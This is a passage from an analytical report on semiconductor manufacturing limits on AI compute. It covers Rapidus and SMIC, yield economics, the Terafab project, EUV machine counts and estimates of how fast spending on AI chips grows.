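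The export controls that denied SMIC its EUV machine also brought it a large and technically demanding customer with nowhere else to go. Intel and Rapidus have both failed to find one. American rules forced TSMC to stop making Huawei's chips in 2020, and Huawei moved to SMIC. ICLE lists this move among its examples of customers that are free to change foundries, although Huawei could not have stayed with TSMC. SMIC's history is hard to use as a measure of what money can do, because the company might have advanced much further with EUV but might never have attempted 7 nm without a captive customer.

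### Rapidus

Rapidus, founded by eight large Japanese companies including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, set out to go straight to 2 nm. Almost all of its money comes from the state, about $15 billion according to *Analysis-Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026). Share capital is only a small part of its funding and reached 425 billion yen ($2.7 billion) in June 2026 (*Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round*, Evertiq, 2026). If a 2 nm fab for 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion to $30 billion, $15 billion would pay for about half of one and leave nothing for research.

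The process comes from IBM, whose laboratory demonstrated a 2 nm chip in 2021, seven years after IBM agreed to give up its fabs. IBM could therefore license a transistor design and a way to make it, but it had no recent experience of mass-producing such chips.

Rapidus completed the early stages quickly. By July 2026, four years after its founding, it had a fab in Hokkaido with working EUV equipment and a prototype 2 nm transistor. James reports that it also had about 60 potential customers, though none had committed to buying in volume.

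The next stage was making memory cells. A logic chip contains static random-access memory (SRAM), small blocks of very fast memory that keep data close to the arithmetic circuits. Each cell usually needs six closely matched transistors, and an advanced chip has hundreds of millions of cells. If a chip has 300 million cells and each has a one in 300 million chance of being faulty, only 37% of chips will have no faulty cells. Designers add spare cells to replace some of the faulty ones, but a laboratory can still make good individual transistors long before it can make a usable memory.

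Rapidus had not made usable SRAM by November 2026, according to unnamed people cited in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. They said the company had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to stay on schedule and was at least several months late. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, also reported that the transistors worked but that combining them into memory cells was proving much harder.

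On 3 December Rapidus announced a delay. It still plans to start making some chips in the financial year ending in March 2028, but others will wait until the following year or later, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Global Times, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that the delayed products are high-performance chips for AI data centres, while simpler ones for cars and robots remain on schedule. Rapidus had expected large orders for the AI chips. It said customers had raised their requirements as AI advanced. This may well be true, but the reports about SRAM suggest that the technology was late as well.

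Rapidus is short of customers partly because customers want to see good yields before they commit, and a foundry needs a steady flow of wafers to improve its yields. Switching is also risky. One executive told Okasaka and Nussey that his company already used TSMC and couldn't switch completely: "If it didn't work out, we couldn't go back to TSMC." State money can pay for trial wafers, but it can't easily replace the pressure and information that come from real orders. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, is more hopeful. He expects TSMC to keep most of the market but sees plenty of customers in the remaining 20% whose orders are too small or too low a priority for TSMC.

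Okasaka and Nussey also quote a government official who said that nobody would know for ten years whether the project had succeeded. Rapidus aims to list its shares by around the financial year ending in March 2032. It is too early to call the project a failure, but $15 billion and four years were clearly enough to build and equip a fab but not to make it productive.

### Why yield is hard to buy

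The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. The table compares a small chip with one of 8 cm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. The last column assumes a $20,000 wafer with room for 65 of the large chips.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip | Wafer cost per working 8 cm² chip |
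| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | About $700 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | About $1,500 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | About $17,000 |

A newcomer with five times as many defects as the leader can still sell small chips, at about one and a half times the leader's cost. Its large AI chips would cost about 25 times as much as the leader's. Companies narrow this gap by switching off the faulty parts of a large chip and selling the rest. The remaining gap still makes AI chips among the last products a new fab is likely to make well, which is why a foundry would normally start with simpler ones. Global Times notes that TSMC also starts with simpler products.

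Lowering D depends largely on tacit knowledge, which engineers can use but can't fully explain to someone else. A process has hundreds of steps, each with many settings, and a small error at one step may only show up weeks later as a fault somewhere else. Engineers learn which combinations of settings matter by processing wafers and tracing the failures. When Intel moved a process from one of its fabs to another, it copied the machines, settings and even minor details of the plant, under a policy named "Copy Exactly", because its engineers couldn't be sure which differences would affect the yield.

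An established company can turn money into output much faster. In 2010 Apple asked TSMC to make its phone processors. TSMC accepted half the order, borrowed $7 billion, invested $9 billion and assigned 6,000 full-time employees to the new fab. Apple's Jeff Williams, quoted by ICLE, said the fab was running in eleven months. TSMC already had the engineers and knew how to start up a fab. A newcomer also has to buy all its tools, while TSMC can reuse many of its own from one generation to the next. ICLE puts the share at 85% to 90%, and Bajarin estimated 60% to 70% for the last major transition.

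Firms with money can hire people who have this knowledge. Liang Mong-song, a former senior research manager at TSMC, joined Samsung, which reached 14 nm slightly before TSMC had its equivalent process ready. He moved to SMIC in 2017, and SMIC started 14 nm production two years later. But both companies already had thousands of engineers and busy fabs, so it's impossible to say how much of the progress was due to him. Hongxin hired someone equally distinguished but didn't have that workforce or any busy fabs, and it produced nothing.

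A licence seems to transfer only the knowledge that a company can put into documents and training, and the buyer has to learn the rest by making chips. Samsung's 14 nm process worked at GlobalFoundries because Samsung was already producing it in volume and GlobalFoundries had years of experience with similar technology. Rapidus, by contrast, licensed a laboratory process and had no production experience of its own.

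### How much the cases can prove

These few cases are not a random sample. Companies usually make very large bids for the leading edge when they are already in trouble, as Intel was, or when a government wants a domestic supplier and will accept poor odds. IBM and GlobalFoundries left because they expected low returns, so their exits don't show whether more spending would have produced a working process. Several of the failed Chinese projects were badly run or worse, and would probably have failed in an easier industry too.

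Some earlier latecomers succeeded. TSMC began behind the leaders, with capital from the Taiwanese state and technology from the Dutch company Philips. Samsung entered memory chips late and became the world's largest producer. ICLE cites a study that attributes Samsung's rise to fast learning from licensed technology, aggressive innovation and well-timed restructuring during crises. Both companies needed many years, and both started when a fab cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A patient backer could then pay for several generations of mistakes, but very few can now that a fab costs $28 billion.

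No newcomer has ever spent as much as the leader, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Rapidus's $15 billion of state support, spread over several years, is a little over a third of what TSMC invested in 2025 alone. The cases show fairly reliably that sums of this size don't buy a place at the leading edge within about five years, but they can't show what $200 billion would do.

### Terafab

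Elon Musk's Terafab project may be a better test. Musk announced it in March 2026 as a chip factory for his companies SpaceX and Tesla, arguing that existing foundries were expanding too slowly to supply them. He aims to make enough AI chips each year to draw a terawatt (a thousand gigawatts) of power.

Foundries such as TSMC expand slowly because they would be left with empty fabs if demand fell, and because a new fab takes years to build and bring to full output. Musk can choose to accept the risk of empty fabs, but Terafab has no obvious way to get a fab to full output faster than TSMC. A customer can also take on some of a foundry's risk without building anything. By late 2021 TSMC had received about $3.8 billion from customers who paid in advance for capacity, according to ICLE. ICLE also reports that Samsung was about to delay its new plant in Texas for lack of customers until Tesla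 placed a large order in 2025.

Published costs for Terafab vary because they cover different amounts of construction. The first figure was $20 billion to $25 billion, roughly the price of a single 2 nm fab. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives $119 billion for the full expansion. In August the governor of Texas announced a plant in Grimes County, north-west of Houston, with a first phase costing $16.8 billion (Kite, 2026, *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*).

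Even the largest of these budgets would pay for only a small part of the goal. A terawatt of AI chips a year is close to a billion processors at about 1,000 watts each. With 40 working processors on a wafer, that takes 25 million wafers a year, or about 2.1 million a month. The table shows how much of this each budget could produce if SpaceX and Tesla spent all of it on 2 nm logic fabs, at $29 billion per 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity, and matched an established foundry's yields.

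| Budget | Wafers a month | Share of a terawatt a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $16.8 billion (first phase) | 29,000 | 1.4% |
| $119 billion (full expansion) | 205,000 | 10% |
| $1.2 trillion | 2.1 million | 100% |

Memory and packaging would cost extra, and a processor made of two large dies needs about twice as much wafer area. By one independent estimate, a terawatt a year would cost more than $4 trillion, about 65 times TSMC's 2026 capital budget. The terawatt is therefore better understood as an ambition than as a funded plan.

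The size of the site raises the same doubt. Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026) reports over 100 million square feet of manufacturing space. Spread over that area, the $16.8 billion first-phase budget comes to less than $168 per square foot for the building and all its machines. Samsung's $14 billion plant at Pyeongtaek cost about $1,700 per square foot of land it occupied. Either the first phase covers only a small part of the Texas space, or most of that space is for something much cheaper than a fab.

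Reports disagree about when construction started. *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (WOAI, 2026) appeared on 13 August, but in October *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still described the facility as proposed. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported in early December that SpaceX had filed permits and that the construction period was beginning. Perhaps Musk held a ceremony in August and the main work began later. In either case, the project secured a site and political support and began construction within nine months of the announcement.

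Terafab plans to use a manufacturing process licensed from Intel. This gives it a better start than Rapidus had, because Intel runs fabs and can send experienced engineers. Terafab also has customers, since SpaceX and Tesla intend to use the chips. But neither company has made leading-edge chips, and a fab that serves only its owners lacks a foundry's advantage of combining orders from many companies. Staff may be another constraint. Evertiq reports at least 3,000 jobs, half the number that TSMC assigned to its new fab for Apple. Terafab will also have to compete with TSMC and others for scarce EUV machines, so some of its output may displace theirs.

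Alex gives 2027 as the target for test chips. TSMC estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build. At that pace, the Texas plant won't be finished before the second half of 2028, so any test chips in 2027 would have to come from another line. Full output would take another one or two years, arriving between 2029 and 2031 if everything goes as well as it does at TSMC. Musk's companies can't wait that long for chips. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that SpaceX was seeking $40 billion, more than twice the cost of Terafab's first phase, to buy chips from Nvidia.

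## Supply counts: how quickly money becomes more AI chips

Companies that need AI chips before new fabs open have to get them from existing ones. Each chip requires logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging, and the scarcest of the three determines how many chips can be finished. Outside researchers have estimated how much of each the industry can supply and how fast that supply can grow.

### What limited AI chips in 2025

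Epoch AI compared the inputs that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025 with the whole industry's output of those inputs. No company publishes these totals. Epoch AI inferred them, and its *Methodology* explains how.

The logic figures come from dividing TSMC's revenue from each process node by an estimated wafer price. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3 nm wafers, which at $20,000 each is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's leading-edge logic, so the world total was about 445,000. The HBM figures come from dividing one supplier's revenue by its market share, and are checked against Micron's published annual totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. The packaging figures are interpolated between analysts' year-end estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity.

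To estimate what the four designers used, Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each sold and adds those that Nvidia and AMD held in stock or were still making. It multiplies these numbers by the amount of silicon, memory and packaging in each type of chip. It also adjusts for the gap of about ten weeks between a logic die leaving the fab and the designer selling the finished chip. Epoch AI repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a range for each result.

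By this method, the four designers used around 400,000 of the 3.2 million to 3.5 million leading-edge logic wafers, or 12%. They also used more than 90% of the CoWoS capacity and HBM, so Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chips in 2025.

The evidence for this is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compares CoWoS use with capacity, so a share above 90% means the packaging lines were nearly full. But it compares HBM use with sales, and HBM has few buyers outside AI, so the share would be high even if memory makers had idle lines. The steep rise in memory prices is better evidence that HBM was scarce.

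The estimates are also uncertain. In about 5% of the model runs for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The share left for everyone else also includes stockpiles and modelling errors. It rose to about 38% of HBM in late 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stocking up ahead of American export controls. Still, errors of this kind are much too small to explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

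Money did not limit the supply of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the year's components cost the four designers about $53 billion, less than buyers spent on AI chips in the last quarter alone.

### How the limit moved in 2026

Packaging capacity roughly quintupled in the two years to the end of 2025. The table's packaging figures up to the end of 2026 are Epoch AI's estimates. The other figures come from 정 (2026), *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, which cites Taiwanese press reports of plans TSMC has shared with its suppliers.

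| Thousands of wafers a month | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoWoS packaging | 13–16 | 35–40 | 65–75 | 90–110 | – | 260 |
| 3 nm logic | – | – | 120–130 | 180 | 210 | – |
| 2 nm logic | – | – | – | 90 | 110 | – |

As packaging capacity grew, leading-edge wafers became scarce too. In January 2026, TSMC's managers said that the supply of their wafers, rather than electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). Packaging was still short in July (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*).

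In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel describes how this affected Google. Demand for Google's AI models jumped in late 2025, and the company asked TSMC for more chips. TSMC replied that it was sold out and might be able to supply 5% to 10% more in 2026. Nvidia had secured most of the 3 nm supply by placing firm orders much earlier. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, so he benefits when people worry about bottlenecks. Many of his figures are SemiAnalysis's own estimates, but some can be checked against companies' later announcements.

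Patel thinks clean-room space is the tightest limit on chipmaking in 2026 and 2027, especially for memory. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. AI models were starting to work with much longer texts, which takes more memory, but memory prices took about a year to reflect this. Manufacturers needed another three to six months to start building, and a memory fab takes about two years to build. Patel therefore expects manufacturers to have little new space for machines before late 2027 or 2028. Money can buy a few shortcuts. For example, Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

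In the meantime, some of the extra money just raises the price of chips that already exist. Patel estimates that owning and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, and that its market rent was about $2 an hour in 2024. By March 2026, some AI companies had signed two- and three-year contracts at up to $2.40, even though newer and better chips should have pushed the rent down.

### Patel's count of EUV machines

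By 2028 or 2029, Patel expects EUV machines to be the main limit. His estimate starts with Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies around five passes each. An EUV machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

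passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. He estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines, and that ASML would add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That makes roughly 700 by the end of the decade:

700 machines ÷ 3.5 machines per gigawatt = 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year

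This total assumes that every EUV machine in the world is used to make AI chips. It is also the rate at the end of 2030, not that year's output. Installing a new machine takes months, as does turning a wafer into finished chips. The 600 machines delivered by the end of 2029 would support about 170 gigawatts.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Patel thinks this is feasible because it is only about a quarter of the total. But Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. Together the four would need more than 250 gigawatts a year, which would leave no machines to make chips for phones or computers.

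The same arithmetic supports Patel's view that EUV machines are not yet the main limit. The world should have about 340 of them by the end of 2026, enough for nearly 100 gigawatts a year if all of them were used to make AI chips. TSMC's 3 nm fabs, at 180,000 wafers a month, could supply only about 39 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, even if they made nothing else.

Patel's figures also suggest that EUV machines account for more of a fab's cost than the IET's count of ten implied. A fab that makes 50,000 3 nm wafers a month would need about 20 EUV machines. At $300 million to $400 million each, they would cost $6 billion to $8 billion.

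### Why higher offers bring few extra machines

The 3.5 machines needed for each gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, equivalent to 2.4% of the roughly $50 billion cost of a gigawatt data centre full of chips. They last for years, so the same machines can support another gigawatt the following year. Doubling their price would hardly affect the cost of AI computing. AI companies could easily afford to pay ASML far more, but ASML couldn't increase production quickly however much they paid.

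The four main parts of an EUV machine are the light source, from San Diego; the stage that moves the mask, from Connecticut; and the optics and the stage that moves the wafer, both from Europe. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each machine by Patel's count. At 65 machines a year, that comes to fewer than 1,200 mirrors, too few for mass production. A small flaw in a mirror's thin layers can ruin the mirror. The two stages accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity, yet successive layers on the wafer must line up to within about 3 nanometres.

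Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on these optics, and their skills take years to learn. ASML's wider supply chain has more than 10,000 suppliers, and a shortage at any important one can delay the finished machine. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then rebuilds and tests it there.

Chipmakers also have no other supplier of EUV machines besides ASML. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to be making many of them. ASML's first EUV machines took five to seven years to get from the laboratory to mass production.

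Patel suggests an investor could offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten machines in two years, then resell that right once chipmakers run short of machines. He doubts ASML would agree. Even if it did, the deal would mainly change who got the machines. It would add to supply only if the offer persuaded ASML and its suppliers to expand sooner.

### The fear of empty fabs

ASML, its suppliers and TSMC could have started expanding earlier, but they have seen many booms end in a glut. Patel also thinks each firm in the chain plans for a little less than its customers want, so Nvidia plans for slightly fewer chips than AI companies need, its suppliers plan for fewer still, and ASML sees only part of the original demand.

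An example shows why a foundry would be careful. Suppose a $28 billion fab makes 50,000 wafers a month and sells each for $30,000. If each wafer costs $10,000 to process (a guess that excludes the cost of the fab), the fab earns $1 billion a month and, ignoring interest, recovers its cost after 28 months at full output. But it takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, so demand has to stay strong for roughly five to seven years after the company decides to build. A fab that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, approved at the end of 2026 would not pay for itself until at least 2031, after the period for which he forecasts very strong demand.

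Wei said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, which quotes him, argues that TSMC has been too cautious, that it came to believe in the AI boom later than its customers did, and that the current shortage represents sales it could have made.

Stratechery is right that TSMC misjudged demand, but that is easier to see in hindsight. TSMC also bears nearly all the loss if it builds too much, whereas if it builds too little, it loses some profit and much of the harm falls on customers who can't get chips. Firm orders like Nvidia's shift some of the risk of overbuilding to the customer, so money has more effect on supply when buyers commit it years in advance.

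### What ASML and TSMC have done since

ASML plans to expand faster than Patel expected. In March he said that even very aggressive expansion would bring it to only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade. In July ASML (2026) announced plans that would take it past 100 a year in 2028. The figures cover only its standard EUV machines, not the newer High-NA type, which TSMC doesn't plan to adopt until 2030.

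| EUV machines a year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 70 | About 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | – | About 110, under study |
| 2030 | A little over 100 | – |

ASML's 2026 total is already more than 45% higher than in 2025, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. But by October the company expected to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and it was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure, as Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported. It also started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

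These plans raise Patel's total only moderately. If ASML's output reaches 110 machines a year in 2028 and stays there, the world will have about 755 machines at the end of 2030, enough for around 215 gigawatts a year. If output keeps growing by 30% a year, there will be about 860, enough for almost 250 gigawatts. Patel underestimated ASML's yearly output, but his estimate for 2030 is still fairly accurate because so many of the machines that will be running then already exist or were in his forecast.

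TSMC's plans changed quickly too. By July 2026, it needed 1.9 times as many tools as it had projected late in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. Its 2026 capital budget rose only about 15% over roughly the same period. Some of the extra tools may be cheaper kinds, and TSMC may not receive or pay for others until later years.

In July, TSMC said that it didn't foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion. By October it was describing the supply of tools as tight, according to 张. It kept its capital budget for the year unchanged, although it could have afforded to raise it, with about $126 billion in cash and securities, roughly twice the budget. This could mean that TSMC couldn't get more tools that year, that it didn't want to take more risk, or that the year was nearly over. Its actions suggest that it wanted to expand. It had nearly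 20 fabs under construction, and it was discussing whether it could run some of the capacity at Musk's planned Terafab. Its new 3 nm fabs also broke with its past practice of adding no more capacity to a node after reaching its target.

Analysts expect the budget to rise to between $75 billion and $90 billion in 2027, but they made those forecasts before most of the autumn fall in chip shares. On the day of TSMC's October call, Focus Taiwan reported that technology stocks had led Taiwan's main share index to one of its largest one-day points losses ever. The PHLX index of American-listed chip stocks finished November a quarter below its level at the start of October, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

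Lower share prices don't directly reduce the supply of chips, because TSMC and ASML pay for expansion mostly from profits. Both companies' sales were still growing in October. But some AI companies and data-centre builders depend on investors for cash, so a long fall in share prices could reduce their orders. It could also make chipmakers more reluctant to build for 2030. So far, the fall shows that Wei had reason to be nervous, but it isn't evidence that demand for chips has dropped.

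### Taking chips from phones

People have predicted several times that a shortage would stop AI computing from growing. The main worry a few years ago was packaging, and then it was electricity. The industry expanded both, and perhaps it will do the same with fabs and EUV machines. Patel argues that these are much harder to build than packaging lines, power supplies and data centres. Amazon has finished a data centre in eight months, while a fab takes two to three years. Past shortages are good evidence that companies will work hard to get around this one, but not that it will ease as quickly.

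Outbidding other buyers is quicker than building fabs, and it is already happening with memory. By Patel's figures, the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and now cost about $150. Cheaper phones have thinner margins, and some Chinese makers have halved production of low-end and mid-range models. Patel projected that worldwide phone sales would fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

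Each phone that isn't built frees less memory for AI than these numbers suggest. Manufacturers have to give up three or four gigabytes of phone memory to make one gigabyte of HBM, the memory used in AI chips, because HBM stores less data on the same area of silicon.

There is less sign of phones losing out in leading-edge logic. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 55% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, and phones brought in 32%. By the third quarter of 2026, 张 reports, the shares were 68% and 21%. Total revenue also grew, however, from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. The dollar amounts show how little phones actually lost:

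| Quarterly revenue | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-performance computing | $18.5 billion | $31.8 billion | +$13.2 billion |
| Phones | $10.8 billion | $9.8 billion | −$1.0 billion |

Revenue from computing chips rose $13.2 billion while revenue from phone chips fell only about $1 billion, so nearly all the gain came from TSMC selling more in total or charging higher prices. The comparison is rough because phone sales vary with the season and revenue doesn't directly measure the number of wafers.

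In theory, AI designers could still take much more of the leading-edge supply, which in 2025 was about eight times what they used, though they can make this gain only once. But AI data centres also need some of the rest for ordinary processors and networking chips. TSMC, which describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic", also doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder. Patel says it prefers to give capacity to ordinary processors because demand for them is steadier. He thinks there is little left to take from phones and personal computers, while Epoch AI's figures suggest there was still a lot in 2025. Both could be partly right, because AI's share has grown since then and not all of the remaining capacity is for sale.

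### Faster machines and older nodes

EUV machines also get faster. ASML sells upgrades for those already in use, and Patel expects their light sources to become about twice as powerful. He left these improvements out of his estimate for simplicity. If the average machine processed 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 machines, and 700 machines could support around 275 gigawatts a year. That speedup would matter more than the increases in output ASML has announced, and it would come partly from machines chipmakers already own. But future chips may need more passes per wafer, which would cancel some of the gain.

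Memory could also need fewer EUV passes. Manufacturers hope to start stacking memory cells vertically around the end of the decade, so that each pass produces many more bits. They would have to replace many of the other tools in their fabs, so stacking is unlikely to help much before 2030.

Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older nodes, and the interviewer put the case for this to Patel. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the much newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion, only about three times as many. Part of that improvement came from better design, which Nvidia could apply to a new 7 nm chip. There may be about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm ones, so even if each 7 nm wafer produced half as much computing as a 3 nm one, they could still add a lot.

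Patel replies that peak speed is a poor measure of how well these chips run real models. A large model runs across many chips (DeepSeek, a Chinese company, ran one of its models on 160), and they constantly exchange data. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. An older node fits less computing on each chip, so more of the traffic must travel over the slower connections between chips. Patel's example is Blackwell, which can be about 20 times as fast as the H100's generation at running some large models, although its peak speed is only two or three times as high.

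Slow connections are a real problem, but the example doesn't show that older nodes cause them. TSMC makes both generations on versions of its 5 nm process, so the 20-fold difference must come from design, memory and networking. Patel accepts that Nvidia could use some of those improvements in a 7 nm chip, though he says others would be impossible. He also accepts that companies may turn to 7 nm if they need computing badly enough to put up with higher costs and power use.

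Older nodes would help most with the shortage of EUV machines. TSMC's first 7 nm process didn't use EUV, and 3 nm wafers account for more than half of the passes in Patel's estimate. But 7 nm chips would still need HBM and packaging, probably more packaging for the same amount of computing, and they would use more electricity. They are a reasonable fallback if only EUV machines are scarce, but they do little about the memory shortage of 2026.

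Replacing HBM with ordinary memory is less promising. It would provide up to four times as many bits per wafer, but the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. One stack of the HBM in Rubin can deliver about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge delivers about 0.06 to 0.13.

### A limit on speed and a limit on quantity

The shortage of machines limits how fast the supply of AI chips can grow, but it doesn't set a permanent maximum. Suppose ASML made 220 machines a year in 2029 and 2030 instead of 110. This would increase the world's total at the end of 2030 by less than 30%, from about 755 to 975, which would be enough for around 280 gigawatts of AI chips a year instead of 215. Doubling production has a limited effect at first because most of the machines in use come from earlier years.

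Over a longer period, the number of machines in use keeps growing even if ASML's annual production doesn't. If ASML made 110 machines a year indefinitely and each lasted 15 years, chipmakers would eventually have 1,650, enough for about 470 gigawatts a year. (The 15-year life is an assumption, though Patel expects machines from around 2020 to still be running in 2030.) ASML could also train more specialists and build more factories, as it has started to do. An estimate of 200 gigawatts for 2030 is therefore a poor guide to what is possible in 2040.

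Extra money for chips in 2027 mostly buys a larger share of existing output, while a firm order for 2030 gives TSMC time to build a fab and ASML's suppliers time to expand. Some current spending is already for later years. Patel says Google's $180 billion budget for 2026 includes deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. Some chipmakers have also asked ASML about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030.

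## Growth models: limits on AI compute and whether AI could loosen them

Shortages of machines limit how many AI chips the industry can make over the next few years. Further ahead, the growth of AI compute also depends on how long buyers can keep raising their budgets and how fast chips improve. Because compute bought equals spending times price-performance, their yearly growth factors multiply in the same way:

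growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

### How the growth divides today

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Performance per dollar is growing 1.49-fold, so spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.49). This matches the roughly 70% annual growth that Epoch AI found in the combined capital expenditure reported by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle between 2023 and early 2026. Measured in doublings, spending accounts for a little over half of the growth in compute, and better performance per dollar accounts for the rest.

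The same division works for other measures of AI compute. Epoch AI published two of the numbers in each row below, and the number with an asterisk comes from dividing one by the other. The supercomputer figures come from an earlier Epoch AI study.

| Growth per year | Compute | Spending | Price-performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold* | 1.49-fold |
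| Training of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.4-fold* |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 1.25-fold* |

Price-performance grows 1.25-fold to 1.5-fold in every row, while spending grows 1.7-fold to 3.5-fold. Training compute has grown faster than chip sales mainly because AI companies have raised their training budgets faster.

The split is approximate because price-performance growth is uncertain, so growth in chip spending could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold. Peak speed also understates some gains. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

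Growth was much faster in 2023, when the compute sold each quarter rose at a rate of about 6-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

If a company wants its compute to grow 4-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.4-fold, its spending must grow about 2.9-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.4). If its spending levels off, the amount of new compute it buys each year grows only 1.4-fold. Its total stock grows faster than that for a while, because the chips it bought earlier still work. If it retires no chips, the stock doubles in the first year, then grows 1.7-fold, 1.6-fold and 1.5-fold in the next three.

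### How long spending can keep growing

Total capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it then grew 2.9-fold a year, it would pass half of today's world output in four years. At 1.7-fold a year, it would equal all of today's world output in about nine years. Neither rate can last that long unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

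The leading AI companies have been able to increase their compute faster than the chip industry grows because they use only part of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of that year. If they start at 20% and grow 4-fold a year while the world's stock triples, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock. Sustaining 4-fold growth would then require the world's AI capital expenditure to more than double every year.

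Anthropic and OpenAI have so far kept raising their compute budgets. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

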